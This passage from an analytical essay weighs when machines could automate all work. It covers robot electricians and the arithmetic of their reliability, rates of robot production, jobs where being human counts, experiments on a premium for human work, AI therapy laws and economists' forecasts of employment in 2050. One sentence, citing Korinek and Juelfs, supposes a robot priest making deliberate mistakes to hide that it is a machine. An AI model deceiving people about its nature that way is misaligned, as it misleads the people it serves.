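Demand also has to keep up with production. Hirschbach, a large carrier, signed a memorandum in April 2026 to buy 500 Aurora trucks, with deliveries starting in 2027. In October Kodiak announced an order from DTL Transport (Guthrie 2026, *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*). These deals are large for the driverless truck industry today, but Hirschbach's 500 trucks are fewer than the number of ordinary trucks sold in the United States in a day.

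### Wiring a house

Electricians are further from automation than truck drivers. The 39 tasks in the 2023 survey included one part of an electrician's work, installing the wiring in a new home. The machine would get a one-sentence instruction and the same information about the house as a person would, but no further human help. The combined forecast was an even chance that this would be feasible by 2040, 17 years after the survey.

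The wording makes the wiring task easier than it first appears. Grace and colleagues required a laundry-folding machine to match the speed of the median clothing-store employee and a LEGO-building machine to use non-specialized robotics, but they set neither condition for wiring. A purpose-built robot that took a month to wire each house and cost ten times as much as an electrician would pass, though it would fail the cost condition for HLMI.

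New homes are also the most orderly places electricians work, because the walls are open, the plans are recent and nobody lives there. In an old house, an electrician may have to find a fault behind plaster, in wiring that earlier owners altered without keeping records. The electrician has to decide which wall to open, work in a crawl space and explain the extra cost to the owner. FAOL requires machines to do all of this, so it could come well after a robot that wires new homes.

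Builders might automate the wiring of new homes without such a robot. A factory can install cables in wall panels before delivery, with every panel at the same height under good light, leaving only the joints between panels to be wired on site. Firms have long automated work this way, by changing the product to suit the machine. Factory wiring would reduce the number of electricians on new sites but would not help with the old house.

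### Judging a robot's reliability

Videos of robots doing housework or assembly are weak evidence of how close robots are to doing this work, because a company can film many attempts and publish the best one. A useful test measures how often the robot succeeds in buildings it has never been in, how long it takes and how often a person steps in. Performance depends heavily on the setting, as it does when radiology software is used at a new hospital, even though scans vary much less than houses do.

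Success rates on single actions can also mislead, because a long job has many chances to go wrong. Suppose wiring a house takes 300 connections and fixings, and each goes right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and the robot never corrects them, the whole job is free of faults with probability *p*³⁰⁰.

| Success on each step | Chance of a house with no faults |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5% |
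| 99.9% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 97% |

Testing greatly reduces faults. Electricians check circuits before they close the walls, and a robot could do the same. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and finds and fixes 95 percent of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000, and the chance of a house with no faults rises from 5 to 86 percent. A robot's ability to detect its own errors may matter more than its dexterity.

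Driverless trucks are one sign of how far machines' manual skill still lags. In 2026 Aurora's software could steer a truck for hundreds of miles at highway speed, but when a tire blew out, the company sent a human to change it. This is not conclusive, because blowouts are rare and a tire-changing robot might not repay its cost even if someone could build a good one.

### How many robots the world would need

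Capable robots would still have to be built in very large numbers before they did most manual work. The number needed to replace each worker depends on how fast the robots work and for how many hours. An electrician works about 2,000 hours a year. A robot that works at half an electrician's speed for 12 hours a day, every day, does the equivalent of 2,190 hours of human work a year, so about one robot replaces one worker. At a tenth of human speed and the same hours, replacing one worker takes between four and five robots.

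More than three billion people in the world have jobs. Suppose that one billion of them do manual work, which is probably too low, that each needs one robot to replace them, and that factories make 100,000 sufficiently capable robots in the first year. This starting figure is an assumption, and it is a hundred times the rate that Roush is aiming for with trucks. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, the total made after *n* years is

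100,000 × ((1 + *g*)ⁿ − 1) ÷ *g*.

Setting this equal to one billion gives the second column below. The last column also caps production at 90 million robots a year, about the number of motor vehicles the world now makes.

| Growth in yearly output | Years to one billion robots | Years with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31 | 34 |
| 50% | 21 | 26 |
| 100% | 13 | 20 |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting point. At 50 percent growth with no ceiling, starting with a million robots a year instead of 100,000 shortens the timeline by less than six years, and needing five robots per worker lengthens it by about four. The table also leaves out wear. If robots last ten years, an industry that makes 90 million a year can never keep more than 900 million in service.

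A single trade could be automated much faster. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, and if all the robots in the 50 percent scenario were assigned to electrical work, there would be enough to replace them in four years. But every other trade would compete for the same robots, and buyers would probably send them first to warehouses and factories, where the work is more regular.

### Why one good robot can be enough

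FAOL requires only that suitable machines "could be built". Suppose that in 2040 a laboratory demonstrates a robot that can do everything an electrician does, and that the design would be cheaper than an electrician once in production. Electricians' work would then meet the FAOL condition, even though the world would have one such robot and millions of electricians. If the same were true of every other occupation, FAOL would have arrived while people still did almost all manual work. Building enough robots would take time even if every customer wanted one at once and no regulator objected, so this delay would add to adoption lags like those that slowed the automation of telephone switching.

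The cost condition complicates this because prototypes are expensive and prices usually fall as factories gain experience. Suppose the first robots cost $400,000 each, a robot must cost $50,000 to undercut an electrician, and the cost drops by 20 percent each time total production doubles. Reaching $50,000 would then take just over nine doublings, or about 640 times the original number of robots. A forecaster who uses the price after mass production would say that machines can already do the job more cheaply, while one who uses today's price would not say so until thousands had been sold. Costs can fall quickly, as with Aurora's second-generation hardware kit, which costs about half as much as its first.

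### Factories that AI runs

All these estimates assume that industry grows at roughly familiar rates. Capable AI could change that, and the case is stronger for HLMI than for earlier technologies. Machines that could do every task could also design robots, run factories, build more factories and mine the metal for them. Output would no longer depend on the supply of human workers, because each new robot would add to the workforce that makes more robots.

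In that situation, the important number is the time a population of robots takes to double, along with its share of factories, mines and power stations. Growing from 100,000 robots to one billion takes 13.3 doublings. That is just over 13 years if each doubling takes a year, less than seven if each takes six months, and a little over three if each takes three months.

Nobody knows how short the doubling time could be. Existing industry could allow a fast start because car plants already make motors, wiring and metal frames in large volumes, and American car makers switched to tanks and aircraft within months in 1942. But the slowest necessary input limits the pace. If a new copper mine or power line takes five years, faster robot assembly soon stops helping. Better engineering could shorten some of those delays, but others come from permits and land disputes, and governments would have to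 choose to speed those up.

Robots also have to be good at factory and construction work before they can multiply in this way, and much of that construction work is electrical. If early robots could manage only orderly factories, human electricians would have to wire the first new plants and might be in greater demand than ever. With a suitable robot in 2040 and doublings every six months, there could be a billion robots by 2047. With 30 percent growth and output capped at the car industry's present level, reaching a billion would take until 2074.

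## Jurors, clergy and chess players

In some jobs, being human is part of what customers or the public want from the worker, or what the law requires. Many people care whether a person or a robot conducts a funeral, and hardly anyone would pay to watch two machines box. Few people care which one wired their house, provided the wiring is safe.

The definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both contain a human-advantage exclusion, which sets aside aspects of work for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous". Grace and colleagues gave only one example, being accepted as a juror, so it is unclear how much work to exclude. The amount excluded affects both when the milestones arrive and how many people still have jobs afterwards.

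### Three readings of the exclusion

On the narrowest reading, respondents ignore only legal barriers. US federal law limits jury service to adult citizens, which excludes machines even though Congress did not write the rule with them in mind.

A wider reading also covers work whose point is that a person does it. A robot that ran a marathon course faster than every athlete would not have won the marathon, because the race is a contest between people. Many believers would say a machine cannot hear confession, however well it answers theological questions. The word "intrinsically" fits these cases better than it fits jury service, because Congress could change the law to admit machines as jurors.

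The widest reading also includes work where customers merely prefer a person, as some do in nursing, teaching, restaurants and art. A machine could still achieve the purpose of the work, but customers would like the result less. It is doubtful whether the human advantage here is intrinsic, because tastes change.

In care work, it can be hard to tell whether people prefer a human or need one. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it oneself in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, and argues that machines have made progress only on understanding. If a dying patient wants to be understood, a machine might one day understand them better than a nurse could. But better software will not help a patient who wants company from someone who can share the feeling, unless machines come to have feelings.

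### What is left of a juror's job

The table applies each reading to a juror. Each row also ignores everything in the rows above it.

| What respondents ignore | What machines must still do better than jurors |
|---|---|
| The rule that jurors must be citizens | Weigh evidence, judge whether witnesses are honest, debate the case and decide what is reasonable |
| The value of judgment by fellow citizens, including a jury's power to acquit someone under a law it thinks unjust | Establish what happened and whether it fits the legal definition of the crime |
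| Any extra trust that the public places in a human verdict | The same, even if nobody would accept the result |

The AI Impacts definition excludes only aspects of an occupation, so on any reading a machine must still do most of the difficult reasoning. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, excluded more when it surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. It told them to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans, such as serving on a jury", which removes the juror's whole job. A machine that could not follow a trial would therefore fail the AI Impacts definition but could still meet GovAI's. The word "culturally" also extends the exclusion beyond legal restrictions, perhaps to conducting a wedding, though a preference for human waiters hardly amounts to a restriction.

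A wide exclusion can only bring a milestone closer. Let *t(a)* be the year when machines can do a piece of work *a* better and more cheaply than people. The milestone arrives in

*T* = the latest *t(a)* among the pieces of work that count.

Taking an item off the list can make the latest date earlier but never later. Suppose machines can wire any house by 2045, reach better verdicts than jurors by 2050, comfort the dying better than nurses by 2080, and do everything else before 2045. If all three count, the milestone arrives in 2080. It arrives in 2050 if respondents exclude comforting the dying as a human advantage, and in 2045 if they also exclude jury service.

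In the 2045 case, nurses and jurors would still be doing work that machines could not yet match, so more people would have jobs at the milestone than on a narrow reading. A forecaster who expects FAOL by 2045 on these terms predicts a much smaller change than one who includes nursing among the jobs to be automated.

The wording probably had little effect on the public's dates. The median respondent in GovAI's survey gave a 54 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. When GovAI combined the answers by the AI Impacts method, the chance reached 50 percent in 2026, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers surveyed in 2016. GovAI's definition was also easier to meet in other ways, since machines had to beat only the median person at "almost all" economically relevant tasks. But a 2017 pilot whose different definition had no such exclusion also produced early dates, and GovAI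 concluded that the definitions were unlikely to explain the difference.

AI researchers seem to have followed the exclusion at least in part. A respondent who counted the legal bar on machine jurors could reasonably have answered that FAOL would never arrive, but very few seem to have done so.

Commentators sometimes overlook the exclusion. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) suggests that people should question the survey's forecast for FAOL, or even rule out FAOL on principle, because putting on a concert partly means employing human performers. But the survey told respondents to set that aspect of a musician's job aside. The objection is a good one to the claim that all labor will actually be automated, because concerts would still employ people.

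### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is the longest test so far of what happens to such a job once machines do it better than people. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had wondered whether professional tournaments and sponsorship would survive such a defeat. Afterwards he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team, but this did not keep people useful for long. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained itself for a day and then beat the best existing chess program in a hundred-game match without losing a game. Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything to a machine's play.

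Ordinary chess between people has done well. Susskind quotes a 2022 New York Times report that the game was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. The International Chess Federation has awarded its grandmaster title to roughly 2,000 players, most of them since Deep Blue's victory. However, the title is for life, and many grandmasters earn their living by teaching.

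Prize money for the world championship has fallen, however. The 1990 match had a prize fund of $3 million, and the 2024 match had $2.5 million, about a third as much after inflation. Computers may not be the cause, because the title was in dispute for years after 1993 and the Cold War rivalry that had drawn sponsors was over. Leading players can now also earn money from online tournaments and streaming.

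A free phone program plays chess better than any grandmaster. If respondents set aside the advantage of being human, playing chess has therefore met the "better and more cheaply" test for many years. Tournament organizers still use human players and ban them from consulting chess programs during games. If this counts as an adoption lag, it has lasted almost thirty years and may never end.

Chess is weak evidence about most other jobs because spectators want to watch people compete, whereas a patient wants a correct reading of a scan. Music is a mixed case. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes that the player piano dates from 1895, yet more than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. A reader replied that the population has grown faster than the number of musicians, so there are about half as many per person as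 in 1900. The musicians who accompanied silent films lost that work when sound arrived, because audiences had mostly come for the film.

EIG also counts 1.9 million American waiters as workers who kept their jobs despite automation, because restaurants have had ordering tablets for over a decade. This example is weaker than it looks because a tablet can take orders and payments but cannot carry plates or clear tables. Many of those waiters may have kept their jobs because machines could not do them.

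### What people pay for human work

In surveys, most people say they value human work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) describes one in which 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for an AI equivalent. The paper treats this as evidence of a real market premium, but respondents can say they would pay more without having to do so.

The best recent test used real money and found no such premium. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three studies with 1,025 Americans. Some participants, including 180 who worked in creative industries, redesigned simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. A language model redesigned the same games on its own, with one attempt at each and no chance to test the result.

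Buyers then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game instead of the original. A computer drew a random price, and they paid it only if it was below their limit, so they had no reason to exaggerate. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people.

To measure the preference for human work itself, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers, but not others, whether a person or an AI had designed each game. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human designers' games when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Knowing that a person had designed a game therefore added about 0.8 cents to its relative value. The published significance test implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way, so the experiment could have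 missed a preference worth up to about 7 cents. In the last study, telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either.

The games lasted about a minute, the buyers and designers were strangers, and an AI agent wrote the code in every case. The result is strong evidence about cheap digital goods from unknown makers but much weaker evidence about a favorite singer or a family doctor. Conlon and Schwardmann make a similar point about markets with superstars and suggest that buyers who knew the maker might behave differently.

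Art buyers seem to care more. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas (2026) describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and of an AI-generated print by 21 percent. Imas attributes the difference to buyers thinking of anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies.

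The art and game results are compatible if the preference for human work depends on what the product means to its owner. *Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2020) reports six earlier studies in which consumers favored human labor more for products with symbolic value, such as those that express the buyer's beliefs. A print on the living-room wall expresses its owner's beliefs better than a one-minute game does.

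Even when people like human work, they may not like it enough to pay more for it. EIG concedes that although craft fairs still sell handmade furniture, factories make the vast majority of the furniture people buy.

**Familiarity.** Before seeing any of the AI's work, the amateur designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and the professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game. Their predictions reflected a belief about quality, which experience can correct. Some of the preference people report for human work may rest on the same belief. Discomfort with machines can also fade as people get used to them, as it did with automatic elevators.

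Buyers who did not know who had designed a game estimated the chance that a human had made it at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human ones. Columbia Business School describes a similar result for 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. Participants generally could not tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could.

A preference can survive this if buyers trust the label. EIG gives the example of a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million before experts identified it as a forgery in 2008. The owner was unhappy even though the picture looked the same as before. But if sellers can pass off machine work as human, honest makers will find it hard to charge more. Lasting demand for human work may therefore depend on reliable proof of who did it, much as chess depends on catching cheats.

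The best evidence on care concerns employment rather than prices. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that Japanese homes that adopted robots also employed more staff and kept them longer. Staff shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, and the homes used restraints less often. However, thriving homes may be more likely to buy robots, and these robots did only parts of the job, so the study cannot show what residents would choose if a machine could do all of it.

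Residents may not get to choose. Insurers, employers and governments often pay for care, and they may choose a machine that the patient would have refused. Allison Pugh, who studied physicians, chaplains and others whose work depends on close contact, told the Stanford Center on Longevity that a machine can perform a person's skill but not replace the relationship between two people. Pugh also found that pressure from automation and from employers' drive for efficiency was already eroding that part of the work.

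### Laws that keep people in the job

Some lawmakers have begun to reserve work for people. Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, and Nevada passed a similar law that June. The original Illinois bill, *HB1806*, allowed companies to offer therapy to the public only if a licensed individual conducted it.

A licensed therapist in Illinois may still use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's consent, for other support. The therapist may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate with clients as a therapist, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans that nobody reviews, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). The state regulator can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for a violation (IDFPR, 2025).

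The law is stricter than the approval and licensing rules in radiology, because a company cannot satisfy it by proving that its software works. But its stated purpose is to protect patients from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. If machines were shown to be safer than human therapists, that purpose would become a reason against the ban, and legislators would have to decide whether they wanted therapists to be human for some other reason.

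The Illinois act does not cover religious counseling, peer support or self-help material. It reserves therapy for people but not pastoral advice, where many would think a person matters more. At least under this law, clergy depend on their congregations' wishes to keep their role as advisers.

Reserving an occupation for humans does not guarantee it any customers. A lonely person in Illinois can probably still talk to a general-purpose chatbot that does not claim to be a therapist. If enough people did so, therapists could lose most of their work even with the law fully in force. Such a law would still prevent full automation in practice as long as a few clients kept coming, but it would not delay HLMI or FAOL.

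### How many people could such jobs employ?

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that employers give to people merely because they are human, even though machines could do the work better and more cheaply. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) cites their examples of priests, judges and lawmakers, and says that people could keep such jobs long after machines equal or surpass them at the work.

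Korinek and Juelfs also see two ways the jobs might eventually pass to machines. If machines became far better than people at the work, it could be hard to defend leaving it to people, especially when a judge's mistake can send someone to prison. Robots might also become so lifelike that nobody could tell them from humans. A robot priest might even make deliberate mistakes to avoid detection. This would work only if the congregation did not know the priest was a robot, so a rule requiring robots to identify themselves could protect human priests' jobs.

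Susskind thinks few people would insist on a human no matter what, and expects many to accept a machine doctor or judge if the results are good enough. The exception is someone who believes it is wrong for a machine to judge a person, however accurate the verdict, because better machines would not address that objection.

The usual objection to counting on these jobs is that there are too few of them. Forethought points out that wages in all of arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of US economic output. It also argues that demand for human work could shrink because enjoying it takes time. If machines offered far better entertainment, going to a concert would mean missing something better, and some people would stay home even if the ticket were free.

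Imas counts many more jobs, including teaching, nursing, therapy and childcare, and expects people to spend more on human contact as they grow richer. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much higher for eating out, entertainment and education. In the discussion of Imas's essay, Philip Trammell objects that the habits of today's rich are a poor guide to the distant future, when there will be new things to buy.

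Much of this disagreement depends on which jobs to include. Athletes, musicians, judges and clergy probably make up less than 1 percent of American workers. Waiters, cashiers and retail sales workers number 9.3 million by EIG's figures, or about 6 percent, excluding teaching and care. But customers merely prefer a person in those larger occupations, so the jobs are more exposed to changes in price and taste.

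The number of customers that each worker can serve also matters. Suppose that each of 340 million Americans wants two hours of human contact a week and that workers provide 40 hours each. If the contact is one to one, as in therapy, this requires

340 million × 2 ÷ 40 = 17 million workers.

If the contact is a concert with 10,000 listeners per performer, 1,700 performers are enough, ignoring rehearsals. Chess can therefore attract a huge audience without employing many players, while even modest demand for individual attention could support many jobs.

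A single surviving human occupation is enough to prevent full automation in practice, however few people work in it. Every preference for human work would have to fade, and every law that reserves work for people would have to be repealed, or the work it protects would have to lose its last customers. That may never happen. A forecaster can therefore expect FAOL this century and still consistently answer "never" when asked when machines will have taken over all jobs.

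## Economists' forecasts of work after rapid AI progress

A few occupations may always need a person, but that doesn't settle how many people would have jobs once machines are highly capable. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) came closest to asking this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists to forecast the US economy in 2050, assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work, down from about 62 percent today. Because this forecast is about employment, it bears on whether labor would actually be fully automated rather than whether it could be.

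### Who answered and what they assumed

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the survey's list of well-known ones, such as Nobel laureates, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, describes the whole group as "leading economists". The other 67 study AI, growth or technological change. Younger and European economists were more likely to reply, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to the other economists, which made the forecasts for the labor force somewhat more extreme.

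Each participant forecast the economy four times, once based on their own expectations about AI and once under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. Participants who thought rapid progress very unlikely still had to forecast its economic effects.

| Scenario for 2030 | Software | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance coding jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
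| Moderate | Does almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people; taxis drive themselves anywhere | 47% |
| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers | Assist in any home or factory | 14% |

Two instructions to respondents make the scenarios comparable with human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into a business could delay its use. They also told respondents that a capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

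The probabilities in the table may be out of date. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely, though its economic forecasts were much the same.

### The forecasts

The labor force participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, excluding people in the armed forces and in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected it to fall to about 59 percent by 2030 and 55 percent by 2050. In the slow scenario, the figures were 61.5 and 59.2 percent. Forecasts for the moderate scenario fell between the two.

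In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast economic growth of 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. The United States economy grew faster between 1951 and 1973, at about 4 percent a year. The table gives the median forecasts for several other measures.

| Measure | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
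| Growth in output per hour worked, late 2040s | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 55% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 3% | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| Median household income, 2050, in 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

Karger and colleagues attribute "roughly half" of the fall in participation to AI, an estimate that comes from comparing scenarios rather than from respondents directly. Participation falls by 7 percentage points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one, where AI should displace few people. The difference of 4.2 points is 60 percent of the fall in the rapid scenario. In a relevant population of about 270 million, that is about 11 million workers, which the paper rounds to 10 million.

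AI's share of the fall could be larger, because the economists expected participation to fall even without much AI. The US Congressional Budget Office projects a participation rate of about 62 percent in 2050, almost the same as today's. If that projection is used as the baseline, AI would account for nearly all of the 7-point fall.

The AI experts were more optimistic than the economists about growth but not about jobs. In the rapid scenario, they expected growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2050 and a participation rate of 54 percent. Superforecasters expected participation of about 55 percent, and the public about 58 percent.

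Participation includes people who are looking for work, so it overstates how many would have jobs. If 55 percent of adults are in the labor force and 6 percent of those are unemployed, then about 52 percent of adults have jobs (55 × 0.94). Today's figure, calculated the same way, is just under 60 percent. If the population stayed the same size, then for every 100 people employed now, about 87 would have jobs in 2050, two decades after AI surpassed people at most tasks. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is a long way from full automation in practice.

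### How sure they were

Economists were much less confident about the rapid scenario than the medians suggest. Each gave a low estimate of participation, with a 10 percent chance that the actual rate would be lower, and a high estimate, with a 10 percent chance that it would be higher. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the medians of these estimates for 2050 were 45.5 and 61 percent. The equivalent range for growth was 1 to 7 percent a year. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent. At that rate, the labor force would have about 46 million fewer people than at today's rate.

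In 2025, the researcher Tom Cunningham argued that disagreement over AI's economic effects was mostly about AI itself, such as how much it will improve, and not about economics. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variance of economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they were spread, into four parts. These are the results for labor force participation in 2050.

| Source of the spread | Share of the total |
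|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% |

By this measure, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI was about 200 times as important as disagreement about how capable AI would become. Part of that is arithmetic, however. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress lowers participation by only about four points compared with the other scenarios, raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent changes the overall forecast by

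0.133 × 4 ≈ 0.5 points.

The likelihood of rapid AI progress can't matter much to people who expect it to have modest effects, but it would matter a great deal to someone who thought such progress would put half the country out of work.

Each scenario also covers a wide range of AI capabilities. Two economists could both answer for the rapid scenario while one pictured AI that barely qualified and the other pictured something far stronger. The resulting difference in their forecasts would appear in the calculation as a disagreement about economics.

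### Whether respondents took the scenario at its word

The forecasts are so close to past experience that respondents may not have fully imagined the world they were asked about. Karger and colleagues discuss two versions of this criticism. First, the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question, so respondents may have started from past values and adjusted too little. Second, some respondents' written explanations departed from the scenario, usually by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

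On robotics, Karger and colleagues reply that respondents departed from the scenario in similar ways, so the departures probably account for little of the disagreement. That supports their split of the variance but not the median forecast, because if most economists assumed, without saying so, that robots would be weaker, they would agree with one another and still have forecast the effects of a different scenario. Karger and colleagues accept that the data display may have influenced the answers.

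Expectations of slow adoption better explain most of the gap. When explaining their forecasts, economists most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of work hours in 2030. Economists also took the robots into account, forecasting that construction, manufacturing and mining would shrink from 13 to 8 percent of the labor force by 2050.

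Their forecast for office work is harder to explain. They expected information, finance and business services to still employ about 20 percent of the labor force in 2050, although AI would by then have been better than people at most cognitive tasks for two decades. The economists seem to have expected AI to help office workers more than replace them. Superforecasters expected the share to fall to 16 percent.

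The scenario itself is also weaker than HLMI in ways that would leave more work for people:

- AI surpasses people at most tasks, whereas HLMI requires every task. The remaining tasks could support many jobs.
- The paper's robots can "assist" in any home or factory, which might still leave a person in charge. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary has them doing nearly all such work faster than people, which is a much stronger claim.
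- AI has only to match the cost of human work. An employer gains little by replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same.

However, the scenario specifies what AI can do in 2030, while the forecast is for 2050. Unless progress stopped, machines would become better and cheaper over those twenty years, and could well reach HLMI. An economist who expected that and still answered 55 percent was making a bold claim that employers would be slow to adopt the machines or that people would find a lot of new work.

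Total hours worked could also fall sharply without changing the participation rate. The rate counts a person who works ten hours a week the same as one who works fifty, so it would stay the same if everyone's working week halved.

### If employers adopt AI quickly

Work could change much faster if businesses adopt AI without waiting. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030, with the speed of adoption as one of the inputs. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. Its three scenarios are illustrations, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

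In the model, AI can affect tasks in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, but not the work of people in other occupations, such as electricians and construction workers. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Economic output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
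| Economic growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls in four steps.

1. AI can do half of the economy's work tasks, and people use it 60 percent of the time on those tasks. It therefore has a part in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of all work, which is almost half of cognitive work.
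2. In 90 percent of those cases AI does the work alone, so 27 percent of all work passes from people to machines. No new tasks replace it. Workers earned 60 percent of income before, so the work they lose accounted for 0.60 × 0.27 = 16.2 percent of spending.
3. The machines do this work for about 45 percent of what it cost before. Customers buy more of it at the lower price, but not enough to keep spending on it at the old level. The model sets that spending at the square root of the new relative cost, √0.45 = 67 percent of what it was, or 10.9 percent of all spending.
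4. Demand for computers and other capital grows faster than supply, which raises the yearly return before depreciation from 11.5 to 13.3 percent. By the same square-root rule, this multiplies the share going to owners of capital by √(13.3 ÷ 11.5) = 1.075.

Capital earned 40 percent of income at the start, so its new share is

(0.40 + 0.109) × 1.075 ≈ 0.55,

and workers receive the other 45 percent.

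In the model, losing 27 percent of the work does not by itself create unemployment. If people could change occupations freely, about one worker in seven would move from cognitive work to the other group, which would employ more people in a richer economy. But changing occupations takes time, for example when a software engineer retrains as an electrician. Korinek and colleagues assume that laid-off cognitive workers search for jobs in the other group only 4 percent as effectively as people already in it, compared with 17 percent in normal times.

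Slow-moving wages also raise unemployment. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' pay fell at once to the level at which employers wanted all of them, only 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. The scenario instead assumes that pay closes half of the gap to that level in a year, so employers lay people off. With very rigid pay, 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The 17.9 percent in the table depends heavily on this assumption about how fast wages adjust, which Korinek and colleagues acknowledge nobody has measured well.

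Workers' total income can hold steady even when their share of the economy's income falls. In the extreme scenario, their share drops from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is 32 percent larger, so their total income is almost unchanged (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.59). Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this the central point. However, cognitive occupations as a group earn 31 percent less, and the other occupations gain nearly as much as the cognitive ones lose.

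Because it leaves out robots, the extreme scenario assumes, if anything, less capable AI than the rapid scenario that Karger and colleagues described. Yet it has growth of 15 percent in 2030, compared with the economists' 3.3 percent, and about twice their unemployment rate of 6 percent. Workers' share of income falls to 45 percent in both, but the economists expected this in 2050, twenty years later than in the extreme scenario. The two studies define that share slightly differently, but most of the difference in timing probably comes from how fast people put AI to use.

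Even so, 88 percent of the labor force in the extreme scenario have jobs in 2030. Many displaced workers eventually find work in occupations that AI cannot do, where wages are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI. With HLMI, no such occupations would remain except those where being human is itself an advantage, so the model is a poor guide to that case.

### Employment effects so far

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues described AI's effects on the US labor market as "relatively muted", even though AI use had grown rapidly. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found in 2025 that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. But Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, with little effect on older workers.

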